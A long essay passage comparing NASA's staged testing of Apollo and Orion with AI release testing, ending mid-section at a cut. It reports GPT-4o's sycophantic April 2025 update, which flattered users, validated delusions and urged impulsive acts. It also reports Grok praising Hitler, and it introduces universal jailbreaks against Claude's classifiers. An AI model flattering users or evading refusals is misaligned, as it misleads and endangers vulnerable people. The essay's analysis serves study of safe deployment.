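The dates in these histories show that engineers did most of the work on Apollo 6's problems after Webb's approval. Tests of possible pogo cures began in late May, and Phillips did not accept the chosen one until 15 July. The *50 Years Ago* article nevertheless attributes the approval to engineers who had "quickly understood and fixed the problems". Some early explanations were also wrong. Time's article attributed the debris from the adapter to thick sheets of paint, but engineers later found that heat had raised the pressure of air and moisture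 trapped in the adapter's honeycomb panels until the skin tore off.

In April, Webb approved a crewed flight that depended on repairs nobody had yet shown to work. The plan was reasonable as long as NASA was willing to use the dummy spacecraft if the tests went badly. Workers took the assembled rocket apart on 29 April and sent its second stage to Mississippi for inspection, modification and further tests. The stage returned in late June.

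### Testing the repairs

Engineers made four main changes before Apollo 8.

| Fault | Change | Ground tests or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pogo | Helium in the valves above the first stage's four outer engines | Engine and valve tests, then a first-stage firing |
| Broken igniter lines | New lines without bellows | Vacuum tests, then a second-stage firing |
| Crossed wires | Correct connections | A check of each valve's wiring |
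| Damaged adapter | Vent holes and a layer of cork | Pressure studies of the panels and inspection of the new adapters |

Fixing the pogo problem took the most work, and at one point about 1,000 engineers from government and industry worked on it. They needed to move the natural frequency of the oxygen pipes away from the rocket's. A pocket of gas can do this because it compresses when the pressure rises, acting as a shock absorber.

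Their first idea was to inject helium into the flowing oxygen. Rocketdyne tried it in six engine tests in California, and the vibration got worse in four of them. Marshall also tried it and saw no vibration. *Chariots for Apollo* does not explain the conflict. According to Larsen, NASA rejected the method because the helium's effect was too strong for engineers to control the frequency under flight conditions.

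Instead, they put the helium in cavities inside existing valves in the oxygen pipes, filling them about ten minutes before liftoff. *Moonport* notes that this suited NASA's rule of changing existing hardware as little as possible. Rocketdyne and Marshall both tested the modified valves. Engineers also built mathematical models from earlier flight data and checked them in a series of tests. In August, they fired a first stage with the new system installed.

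The firings could show that the helium system worked and that the pipes responded as expected. But a single stage held down on a stand does not stretch and compress like a complete rocket in flight, so engineers had to calculate how the whole rocket would behave. In separate tests, they examined the structure of a partial stack, which included a lunar module, a command module and the top of the third stage. They finished on 27 August and found no need for major changes.

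The igniter-line tests were much closer to flight conditions. Engineers knew that a vacuum made the old lines fail, and they could create one on the ground. They removed the bellows, tested the new design at the Arnold Engineering Development Center in Tennessee, and vacuum-tested the other flexible lines on the upper-stage engines. A second stage with the redesigned lines then fired successfully in August.

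### Whether the decision was defensible

The evidence on the igniter lines strongly supported flying a crew. Engineers had reproduced the failure, discovered why earlier tests had missed it and tested the replacement under the condition that had exposed the fault. Another uncrewed flight would have been a useful check, but it would have tested only six more J-2 engines.

Pogo was harder to dismiss because it came from the parts of the whole rocket interacting, and the earlier calculations had been wrong. A single uncrewed flight with the new valves would have been especially informative because it would have tested that interaction, which the ground tests could not reproduce.

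NASA had learned this on Gemini, whose crews flew on a modified Air Force missile, the Titan II. In December 1962, engineers fitted a missile with a device meant to reduce pogo, relying on a model they thought was accurate. Larsen reports that the vibration rose to 5 g and forced the engine to shut down early. The model had left out the effect of bubbles at the pump inlets. NASA then insisted that a cure work in flight before Gemini used the rocket. Three uncrewed missiles flew with an improved system between November 1963 and January 1964, and all met the 0.25 g limit.

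By 1968, engineers understood pogo better and knew that a gas cushion could cure it. A test flight would also have cost more, because NASA would have had to use up a Saturn V, whereas the Air Force was already flying Titan IIs to test its missile. This difference in cost explains why NASA accepted less evidence than it had demanded for Gemini, but it did not make the calculations any more reliable.

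The risk was easier to accept because the crew had a means of escape. The capsule's escape rocket stayed attached until after the first stage had finished firing, so it was available throughout the period when pogo had occurred. The launch vehicle also had an emergency detection system that could trigger an abort automatically. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that on Apollo 6 this system had registered one of the two votes needed to end the mission.

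Low and the chief astronaut, Donald Slayton, did not want pogo to trigger an automatic abort. Low and George Hage, Phillips's deputy, ordered a sensor that would show the strength of the vibration so that the commander could decide whether to abort. But according to Time, the vibration on Apollo 6 would have prevented astronauts from reading their instruments or operating switches. A commander might therefore have had to act before the vibration became that strong.

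Marshall's director, Wernher von Braun, argued that a crew would probably have survived Apollo 6, although he admitted that "with three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon". If he was right, another such failure was more likely to end the mission than to kill the astronauts. That and the option of an uncrewed flight made Webb's decision defensible, but the evidence for the pogo fix was weaker than the evidence for the new fuel lines.

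The fix worked on Apollo 8, but a different pogo appeared in the second stage, where the centre engine vibrated against the bottom of the oxygen tank about 18 times a second. The vibration was too weak in the cabin to threaten the crew. Urquhart notes that engineers had seen no second-stage pogo on the two uncrewed flights, but that those flights had limited instruments for detecting it. Another uncrewed flight might have found the problem if NASA had added the right sensors. The ground tests had concentrated on the faults that Apollo 6 revealed, so their success was weak evidence that the rocket had no other faults.

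NASA kept flying crews while it looked for a fix. On Apollo 9, engineers raised the pressure in the oxygen tank, but the vibration at the engine reached 12 g, close to the structure's estimated limit of 15 g. Later crews flew with a plan to shut the centre engine down early. A device to suppress the vibration was ready for Apollo 13 in April 1970, but NASA left it off, partly because of the schedule and partly because calculations suggested that the vibration would limit itself. On that flight, the vibration reached an estimated 34 g before a pressure sensor shut the engine down. Larsen reports that investigators thought the structure could have survived only one more cycle of growth.

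## Orion: an uncrewed flight finds a fault and a crew flies a different fix

Orion, NASA's current Moon capsule, has a heat shield made of Avcoat, the material that protected Apollo. In December 2022, pieces of the charred shield broke off during entry as Orion returned from the Moon on the uncrewed Artemis I flight. Engineers had modified the faulty parts after Apollo 6 before a crew flew, but this time NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Orion first flew the new path in April 2026, with four astronauts aboard.

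### From honeycomb cells to blocks

Orion's first flight, on 5 December 2014, was a short uncrewed trip around the Earth. Its shield was a hand-filled honeycomb like Apollo's, as Marín explains in *Artemisa II* (2026). For Artemis I, NASA replaced the honeycomb with 186 separately moulded blocks bonded side by side onto a carbon-fibre base 16.5 feet (5 metres) across.

The blocks were cheaper and quicker to make. With the honeycomb, workers had to fill about 300,000 cells one at a time, cure the material with heat and machine it to shape. Lockheed Martin, which is leading the shield's development, says blocks machined in advance took a quarter of the time, according to Space.com columnist David.

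But the honeycomb had also helped to hold the shield together. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who worked on thermal protection for two decades, became the best-known critic of Orion's shield. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) writes that Apollo's engineers expected solid blocks of Avcoat to crack, and chose the honeycomb because its walls would stop a crack from spreading. He also says that engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center formally objected to dropping the honeycomb after the 2014 flight, and that the programme's leaders dismissed the objection.

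The Avcoat itself was also different. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that a slight change in the recipe affected its permeability, or how easily gas can pass through it. Apollo's engineers had known that permeability mattered and designed for it. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* quotes Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, describing a "dissolution of the understanding" of how to make Avcoat in the decades since Apollo.

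Apollo 4's good result was therefore weak evidence for Orion. That flight tested an older recipe of Avcoat in a honeycomb, whose cell walls would stop a crack that could spread through one of Orion's blocks. Orion's 2014 flight did not test the blocks either. NASA needed to test them in a real entry, and Artemis I was the first flight to do so.

### What came back from Artemis I

Artemis I lasted 25 days and ended in the Pacific on 11 December 2022. The capsule entered the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 miles per hour (about 11,000 m/s) and landed 2.1 nautical miles from the recovery ship.

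The shield did very well by the measure that had mattered most on Apollo 4. Berger (2026) reports in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that the base under the Avcoat reached 160 °F (71 °C), against a limit of 500 °F (260 °C). The cabin stayed at around 24 °C, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe.

The recovered shield looked much worse than expected from those temperatures. In more than 100 places, char had cracked and come away in chunks instead of wearing down evenly. Some cavities were over an inch deep, according to a news report reposted in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*. The blocks were only about 1.5 inches thick. If NASA had relied on temperature readings and never recovered the shield, it could have concluded that the shield had worked properly.

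NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency, thought the damage posed a significant risk to future crews. Its report *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes two dangers besides heat getting through a thinned shield. The first was that the fragments were large and numerous enough that they could have damaged the structure and caused a parachute to fail, although the auditors found no evidence that any had struck the capsule. The second was that hot gas could enter past a melted bolt and break up the vehicle. Three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module had melted more than expected, and engineers traced the wrong prediction to a discrepancy in their model of the bolts' heating.

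### How gas cracked the shield

Engineers had fitted the shield with pressure sensors, strain gauges and temperature sensors at several depths, so they could reconstruct the conditions it had been through. They cut about 200 samples from it and ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns, according to NASA's account of the investigation. Some tests used arc jets, and others used lasers to imitate radiation from hot air.

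Before the flight, engineers had identified small areas of the shield that were more permeable than the rest. The most useful clue was that none of these areas had cracked or lost char.

That pointed to trapped gas from the resin. Orion's blocks let little gas through until they charred, so gas escaped mainly through the char. Whether enough char formed depended on how strongly the air heated the surface, which varied a great deal on Artemis I. The capsule flew a skip entry, in which it dips into the atmosphere, uses its lift to climb back out and then descends again. The skip lets it fly further, which gives controllers a wider choice of landing sites.

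During the first dip, strong heating produced permeable char and most of the gas escaped. As the capsule climbed, the heating dropped and the char stopped growing, but the Avcoat underneath was still hot and kept producing gas. The gas could not escape, so pressure built up until the material cracked. When the capsule descended again and the heating resumed, the weakened char broke away.

Engineers checked this explanation by reproducing the damage in an arc jet. They heated a test block made partly of permeable and partly of impermeable Avcoat, and comparing the two helped confirm the cause. A review team from outside the investigation, led by former flight director Paul Hill, spent three months examining the evidence and agreed.

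Camarda does not accept the whole account. He cites a chart by NASA's engineering safety centre that shows when each piece of material came off during entry. By his reading, 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large chunks came off in the first four minutes, during the first pulse of heating. If so, the pause between the dips cannot have caused all of the damage. NASA could still be right that gas caused the damage, but have an incomplete account of when.

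### Why harsher ground tests missed the fault

Before Artemis I, NASA tried to reproduce a skip entry on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight. The heating formed permeable char that let the gas escape, so the blocks behaved as expected.

Milder heating caused the fault in Orion's blocks, although engineers often assume that a part which survives more heat will survive less, and so treat a harsher test as a safer basis for a decision. Ground testing made Orion's Avcoat look better than it was in flight, whereas it had made Brooks's nylon ablator look worse than it would have been. An AI developer could make the same mistake as Orion's engineers by testing a safeguard only against the most aggressive attacks, which may reveal little about how it handles a mild request.

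Engineers needed measurements from Artemis I to know which flight conditions to match in the arc jet, and they had to upgrade the arc jet before it could match them.

They may have had one warning, three years before the flight. Camarda found a figure in the review team's report showing cracks and lost material in a 2019 arc-jet test, and he accuses the programme of dismissing the result. NASA officials told Berger's meeting that the test had contained hints of the problem, but that the finding was ambiguous and did not cause great alarm at the time. The public cannot judge how clear the warning was, because NASA blacked out most of the report.

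### The choices for Artemis II

NASA already had the next shield by the time engineers understood the fault. Workers had finished bonding its blocks in July 2020, more than two years before Artemis I flew. Krishna (2026) reports in *Artemis II's last test* that this shield was even less permeable than the first. NASA had made it less permeable so that the bonds between the blocks and the capsule would be easier to test.

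A staged test is most useful when its result can still change the next stage. The uncrewed flight was less valuable because NASA had already built the hardware for that stage. Kshatriya said the remaining options were to change the material or change the environment, and NASA considered several versions of each.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a new, more permeable shield | Removes the cause | A delay of 18 months or more |
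| Use the capsule or shield intended for Artemis III | Removes the cause | Extensive changes to both capsules |
| Fly the crew in low Earth orbit | Tests life support without lunar-return heating | No further test of the shield at lunar-return speed |
| Fly around the Moon again without a crew | Tests any fix at no risk to astronauts | Uses up a rocket and delays the first crewed flight |
| Keep the shield and change the entry path | Avoids replacing any hardware | The crew would be aboard for the new path's first flight |

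According to Berger, NASA may have considered the Artemis III hardware most seriously. Kshatriya told him the two capsules were too different to swap easily because only the later one could dock with other spacecraft. Kshatriya also said NASA was trying to move as fast as it could.

In December 2024, NASA announced that it would change Orion's reentry path. The capsule would still dip, rise and descend, but the climb would be shorter and less pronounced, so the heating would ease for less time. Berger gives the time under heating as 8 minutes, down from 14 on Artemis I, while Marín gives 13 minutes, down from 20. They may have counted from different points, but the reductions are similar, at six and seven minutes.

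The new path limited Orion to 1,775 nautical miles (3,287 km) between entering the atmosphere and the end of the heating, which cut the available launch times by about half and made it harder to steer around bad weather. The shield would also face somewhat stronger heating for a couple of minutes, which NASA's engineers wanted because it would keep the char permeable. But NASA OIG had warned in May 2024, before NASA chose the new path, that a different path could worsen the char loss or introduce new failures.

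AI developers have a similar choice between retraining a faulty model and restricting who may use it and for what. Restricting use is usually quicker, but it works only if the developer has correctly identified the conditions that bring out the fault and can keep the model away from them. Avoiding such conditions is easier for NASA, which steers its own capsule, than for an AI developer, which has much less control over what users ask.

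### The dispute over flying a crew

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025 and reviewed the decision within weeks. On 8 January 2026, he brought the engineers together with Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, and let two reporters attend, including Berger. Berger and Camarda agree that Isaacman opened by saying he had accepted the plan, so the meeting was a chance to persuade the critics rather than to reconsider the decision.

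Camarda's main complaint was that NASA could not predict the failure it was trying to prevent. Its engineers had calibrated their program, the Crack Indicator Tool, on samples four to six inches wide. The shield is at least 33 times as wide. According to Camarda, the program could identify conditions in which a crack might start, but could not calculate how the crack would grow or when a chunk would break off. Permeability could also vary by a factor of 1,000 or more within a single block, which made the gas pressure very hard to calculate. A more complete model by a retired NASA researcher could not predict the loss of chunks either.

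Because so much material had come off early on Artemis I, he expected that changing the trajectory "would do little" to prevent the same damage. He also thought the new shield was more likely to break up because it was less permeable than the old one. He told Berger that he "would never be happy accepting a workaround" on what he considered the worst version of the shield.

Others shared his doubts. Dan Rasky, a specialist in heat-shield materials who had worked at NASA for more than 30 years, opposed flying astronauts on the capsule, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *NASA Confident, But Some Critics Wonder if Its Orion Spacecraft is Safe*. The heat-shield engineer Ed Pope objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

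NASA replied that it had found the cause, reproduced it and shown in the arc jet that the new path would greatly reduce the cracking. This was good evidence, but it did not fully answer Camarda, because engineers can know why a material cracks without being able to calculate how a whole shield will behave. Olivas told Krishna that Camarda was "100 percent accurate" about the gaps in NASA's physics.

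Shortly before the January meeting, Olivas had been reluctant to fly on Orion, but afterwards he said he would. He changed his mind because of an analysis that did not depend on NASA being right about the cracks.

### Planning for a failed shield

The engineers called this work "what if we're wrong" testing. They assumed that large sections of Avcoat had come off, leaving the carbon-fibre base exposed, and heated samples of the base intensely for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. The longest tests exceeded the eight minutes of heating that Berger gives for the new path.

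They concluded that the structure would hold, the crew would survive and the capsule would still be watertight when it landed. Camarda dismissed the work as a "torch test" and thought NASA had presented it in desperation because its other arguments had not persuaded everyone.

The tests of the base were nevertheless the strongest part of NASA's case, because they were useful even if engineers had not understood the fault. The crack program and the arc-jet tests of the new path both depended on that understanding. But the base tests used heated samples, which do not reproduce hot gas flowing through a ragged hole in a full-size shield. As Berger describes them, they also covered only heat, not the danger of debris hitting a parachute.

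The astronauts also had doubts at first. Berger reports that the commander, Reid Wiseman, was quite sceptical, and that all four came to accept the plan after following the investigation. Their consent matters ethically, since they were the ones at risk and had seen the data, but it adds little to the technical evidence.

### The landing on 10 April 2026

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and flew around the Moon. Orion entered the atmosphere at 39,688 km/h (11,024 m/s) and landed in the Pacific off San Diego on 10 April. NASA's *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown* (2026) describes photographs that Navy divers took of the shield underwater soon after landing.

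On 15 October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. Marín's summary lists nine places where material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA estimated that cracking and char loss had fallen about tenfold. The earlier erosion around the bolts did not recur, but engineers had also modified the bolts and added insulation, so the new path may not be the only reason.

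### How far the outcome vindicates the decision

The safe landing is weak evidence about how dangerous the flight was. Before launch, Pope told Scientific American, in *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, that he estimated the chance of a heat-shield failure at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He still thought the mission would probably succeed, since even at 1 in 5 the shield had an 80 percent chance of holding.

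Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the risk was 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000. A safe landing was 80 percent likely in the first case and 99.9 percent likely in the second. By Bayes's rule, the landing should raise their confidence that the risk was 1 in 1,000 from 50 percent to 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.8), or about 56 percent. If the two possibilities had been 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, their confidence would have risen only to 50.5 percent.

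The Space Shuttle gives another reason for caution. Camarda says that before his flight in 2005, analysts put the chance of losing the shuttle to one piece of foam insulation at 1 in 10,000. The foam came off during launch and narrowly missed the wing. The crew got home safely, but that didn't show the estimate was right.

The condition of the Artemis II shield is much better evidence than the crew's survival, because the two sides had predicted different amounts of damage. Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, had predicted some char loss but far less than before. Camarda had predicted that the new path would make little difference. The number of damaged places fell by 91 percent, even though both Camarda and Krishna describe this shield as less permeable than the first. This strongly favours NASA's view that the entry path was an important cause.

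The Artemis II flight does not show that NASA understood the fault completely. Berger reports that the two flights' paths were similar for the first two and a half minutes. If Camarda's 40 to 45 percent applied to damaged places as well as to chunks, Artemis I would have lost char in more than 40 places within four minutes. Artemis II lost char in nine places during the whole entry. Perhaps most of the early damage on Artemis I came after the paths diverged, or perhaps some other difference between the shields helped. Camarda's objection to the crack program also stands, since a flight that lost few chunks does little to support a program that cannot predict lost chunks.

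The result also does not show that NASA needed to put people on board. An uncrewed flight on the same path would have produced the same count of damaged places. A crewed flight had other uses, including the first full test of Orion's life support, but NASA could have tested much of that in low Earth orbit. NASA had good evidence for changing the path and a credible backup if the change failed. Its reasons for trying the new path with astronauts aboard were largely about time and money, and a good landing does not change how strong those reasons were in December 2024.

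### The next shield

NASA will have to make a similar decision again. In January 2026, Berger reported that NASA was building the Artemis III heat shield with Avcoat that is more permeable. The mission was then supposed to land astronauts on the Moon, but NASA (2026) now plans to fly four astronauts in low Earth orbit in 2027. NASA's *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion* (2026) shows the crew with their capsule on 17 November.

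Under that plan, the new shield will carry people on its first entry. The heating will be milder than on a return from the Moon, but mild heating is what allowed gas to build up in the old blocks, so engineers should learn something about whether the new blocks let gas out. They will learn much less about how the more permeable material wears under the strongest heating.

The permeable shield's first entry at lunar-return speed will therefore come on a later mission. NASA is making these shields for astronauts returning from Moon landings, so a crew will probably be aboard unless NASA adds an uncrewed flight. Apollo's crews also tried their new capsule in low orbit before going to the Moon, but by then NASA had flown most of that capsule's shield at lunar-return speed on Apollo 4. The nearest equivalent for Orion's new Avcoat is Artemis I, on which a few permeable patches went through a lunar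 return without cracking.

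## GPT-4o in April 2025: a behaviour change that passed its tests

In April 2025, after several stages of testing, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas NASA could not withdraw a faulty heat shield during re-entry.

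OpenAI had intended the update to improve the model's personality and helpfulness, not its safety. But the update weakened an existing safety measure by reducing the influence of a part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

### How the training changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains that the company scores a model's responses during training by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

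The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

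OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem mainly to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The updated model praised bad ideas. It told one mocking user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Other responses were more dangerous. OpenAI admitted that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

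### Offline tests and expert checks

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared prompts without involving users. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and overall usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it.

Separate safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly tested for harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. A model that harms a well-meaning person by agreeing with them could pass most of these tests. OpenAI could have tested for this, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

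OpenAI's staff also talked to the new model, a stage they called a "vibe check". Some thought it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as an objection to the launch. In either case, people had noticed a problem that the formal tests missed.

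### The live comparison with users

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their behaviour with that of users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried HH seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were more likely to come back daily.

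This result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings to train the model. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. Testing more users would have made the measurement more precise but would not have solved this problem, much as more engine firings in air could not have exposed the weak fuel line on Apollo 6.

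*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers deliberately trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. A moderate weight on the reactions raised their rate by 9.7 percent, and a heavy weight raised it by 28 percent. The heavily weighted version would have ranked first on reactions alone, but it also had the most visible fault of the three, which was that it began to end conversations unnecessarily.

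An A/B test can also miss harm that is serious but rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. Suppose a new model raised that share by a quarter, and a company compared 100,000 users of the old model with 100,000 users of the new one. It would expect about 70 cases in the first group and 88 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 87,500 more people showing these signs. In April 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not have counted such cases in a test of any size.

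### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) agreed, and thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on checks.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, and a company that blocked every launch on a vague feeling would release very little. But instead of blocking the launch, OpenAI could, with little effort, have asked the testers what felt wrong, written a few dozen prompts to provoke that behaviour and compared HH with older versions.

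OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the company had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success. Sycophancy could raise that rate, so the fault looked like an improvement.

A trial can therefore find some faults that nobody has decided to measure. The testers noticed this one, but they had no way to turn their concern into evidence and no authority to delay the launch until somebody had done so.

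### Release and rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and edits its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
| About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete |

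OpenAI's accounts do not give the number of people who used HH, but it was probably in the hundreds of millions, because OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and GPT-4o was the default model. The flattery was so obvious that users complained right away after general release, but a subtler fault could have lasted much longer.

OpenAI meant the prompt edit to limit the harm quickly, but the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on a later model, notes that such edits affect a model's responses less than training does. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

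Rollback also depends on having a good version to return to. OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Live comparisons can also miss a fault that grows over several updates, because if a company compares each version only with the one before it, no single step may look alarming.

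Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only about four days, so these cases are not evidence about it in particular. They do suggest that the danger existed before HH and continued after it was removed.

### What OpenAI did about its promises

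In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to improve its A/B tests. It also planned, "in some cases", to let volunteers try a model before launch. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI did introduce sycophancy tests. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were also 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The A/B figures came from a random sample of responses, so these live tests directly measured sycophancy, which the April test had missed.

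However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that training against visible sycophancy will eventually produce a subtler kind that people do not notice. The live results make it unlikely that the model had only learned to do well on a fixed set of prompts, but they would not reveal flattery that the scoring method failed to recognise.

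OpenAI kept adding related tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance, that the company used to assess a default model launched on 3 October 2025.

There is less evidence of the volunteer trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before that model's release, but a selected group may not include the people most vulnerable to a flattering chatbot.

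Users also made it harder for the company to act on what it found. Many complained that GPT-5 was cold or had forgotten their rapport with the old model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, restored it after protests and retired it in February 2026. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman announced in October 2025 that a new version would let people choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent.

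OpenAI faced a difficult case for its promise to block launches in August 2026, when it prepared new default models for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the accompanying safety report, describes simulated conversations designed to provoke bad responses about self-harm. The share of unacceptable responses tripled, from 3.3 percent for the previous model to 9.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new ones. OpenAI launched the model anyway, because a live experiment had shown no increase in such responses, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

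As in April 2025, good results from users outweighed a warning from another test. But this time the live experiment measured the harmful behaviour itself rather than whether people liked the model. The offline conversations were also deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them than every earlier model in the comparison except its immediate predecessor. The launch was more defensible than HH's, though it is in some tension with a promise to block launches on proxy measurements even when A/B tests look good. The report has no section on sycophancy, so it does not show whether the 2025 improvement has lasted. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, some users said the flattery was as bad as ever, but the reporter's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

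OpenAI has also developed a test that is closer to an uncrewed flight than an A/B test, which exposes real people to whatever is wrong with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response, and having a new model write a replacement that no user sees. Across several releases, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

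The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and even one in 200,000 is 5,000 cases in a billion messages. It might have caught HH's extravagant praise if OpenAI had used it to look for sycophancy, but it simulates only one response at a time, so it could not show how weeks of agreement affect a person.

### Grok and a change that avoided the tests

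In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the model had accidentally added old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, which xAI said led it to echo extremist posts. xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon, 16 hours after the update.

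In its full statement, reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, xAI said it already tested both new models and the instructions given to Grok. OpenAI had tested its faulty model but underestimated the fault, whereas xAI apparently never tested the combination of model and instructions that went live. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions and simulated the posts that had triggered Grok's behaviour. It also said it had added monitoring and pre-release processes, but gave few details.

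xAI had made a similar promise two months earlier. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May, the company blamed an unauthorised change and said it would prevent anyone from altering the instructions without review. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what checks it had actually introduced. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) listed sycophancy among the tendencies the company measures in its models. That could catch a failure like July's only if xAI repeats the measurements on the complete system, instructions included, whenever the code around the model changes.

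## Constitutional Classifiers: a safeguard tried before the model that needed it

The updates to GPT-4o and Grok changed the behaviour of the whole chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a safeguard that runs alongside a model, so it could try the safeguard on one model and later use it on another. The trials began in 2024 and led up to the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the first model Anthropic thought might need the protection. NASA had done something similar on Apollo 4 by putting most of the revised heat shield on an older capsule.

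### Why Anthropic looked for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the refusal. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. It expects that someone without expert training would need detailed, reliable answers to dozens of questions, over weeks or months, to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

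Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, illustrate this with a simple model of a project that fails if any step fails. A full answer gives a 95 percent chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives a 50 percent chance. They assume that an attacker facing the safeguard gets a full answer 60 percent of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The average chance per step is then

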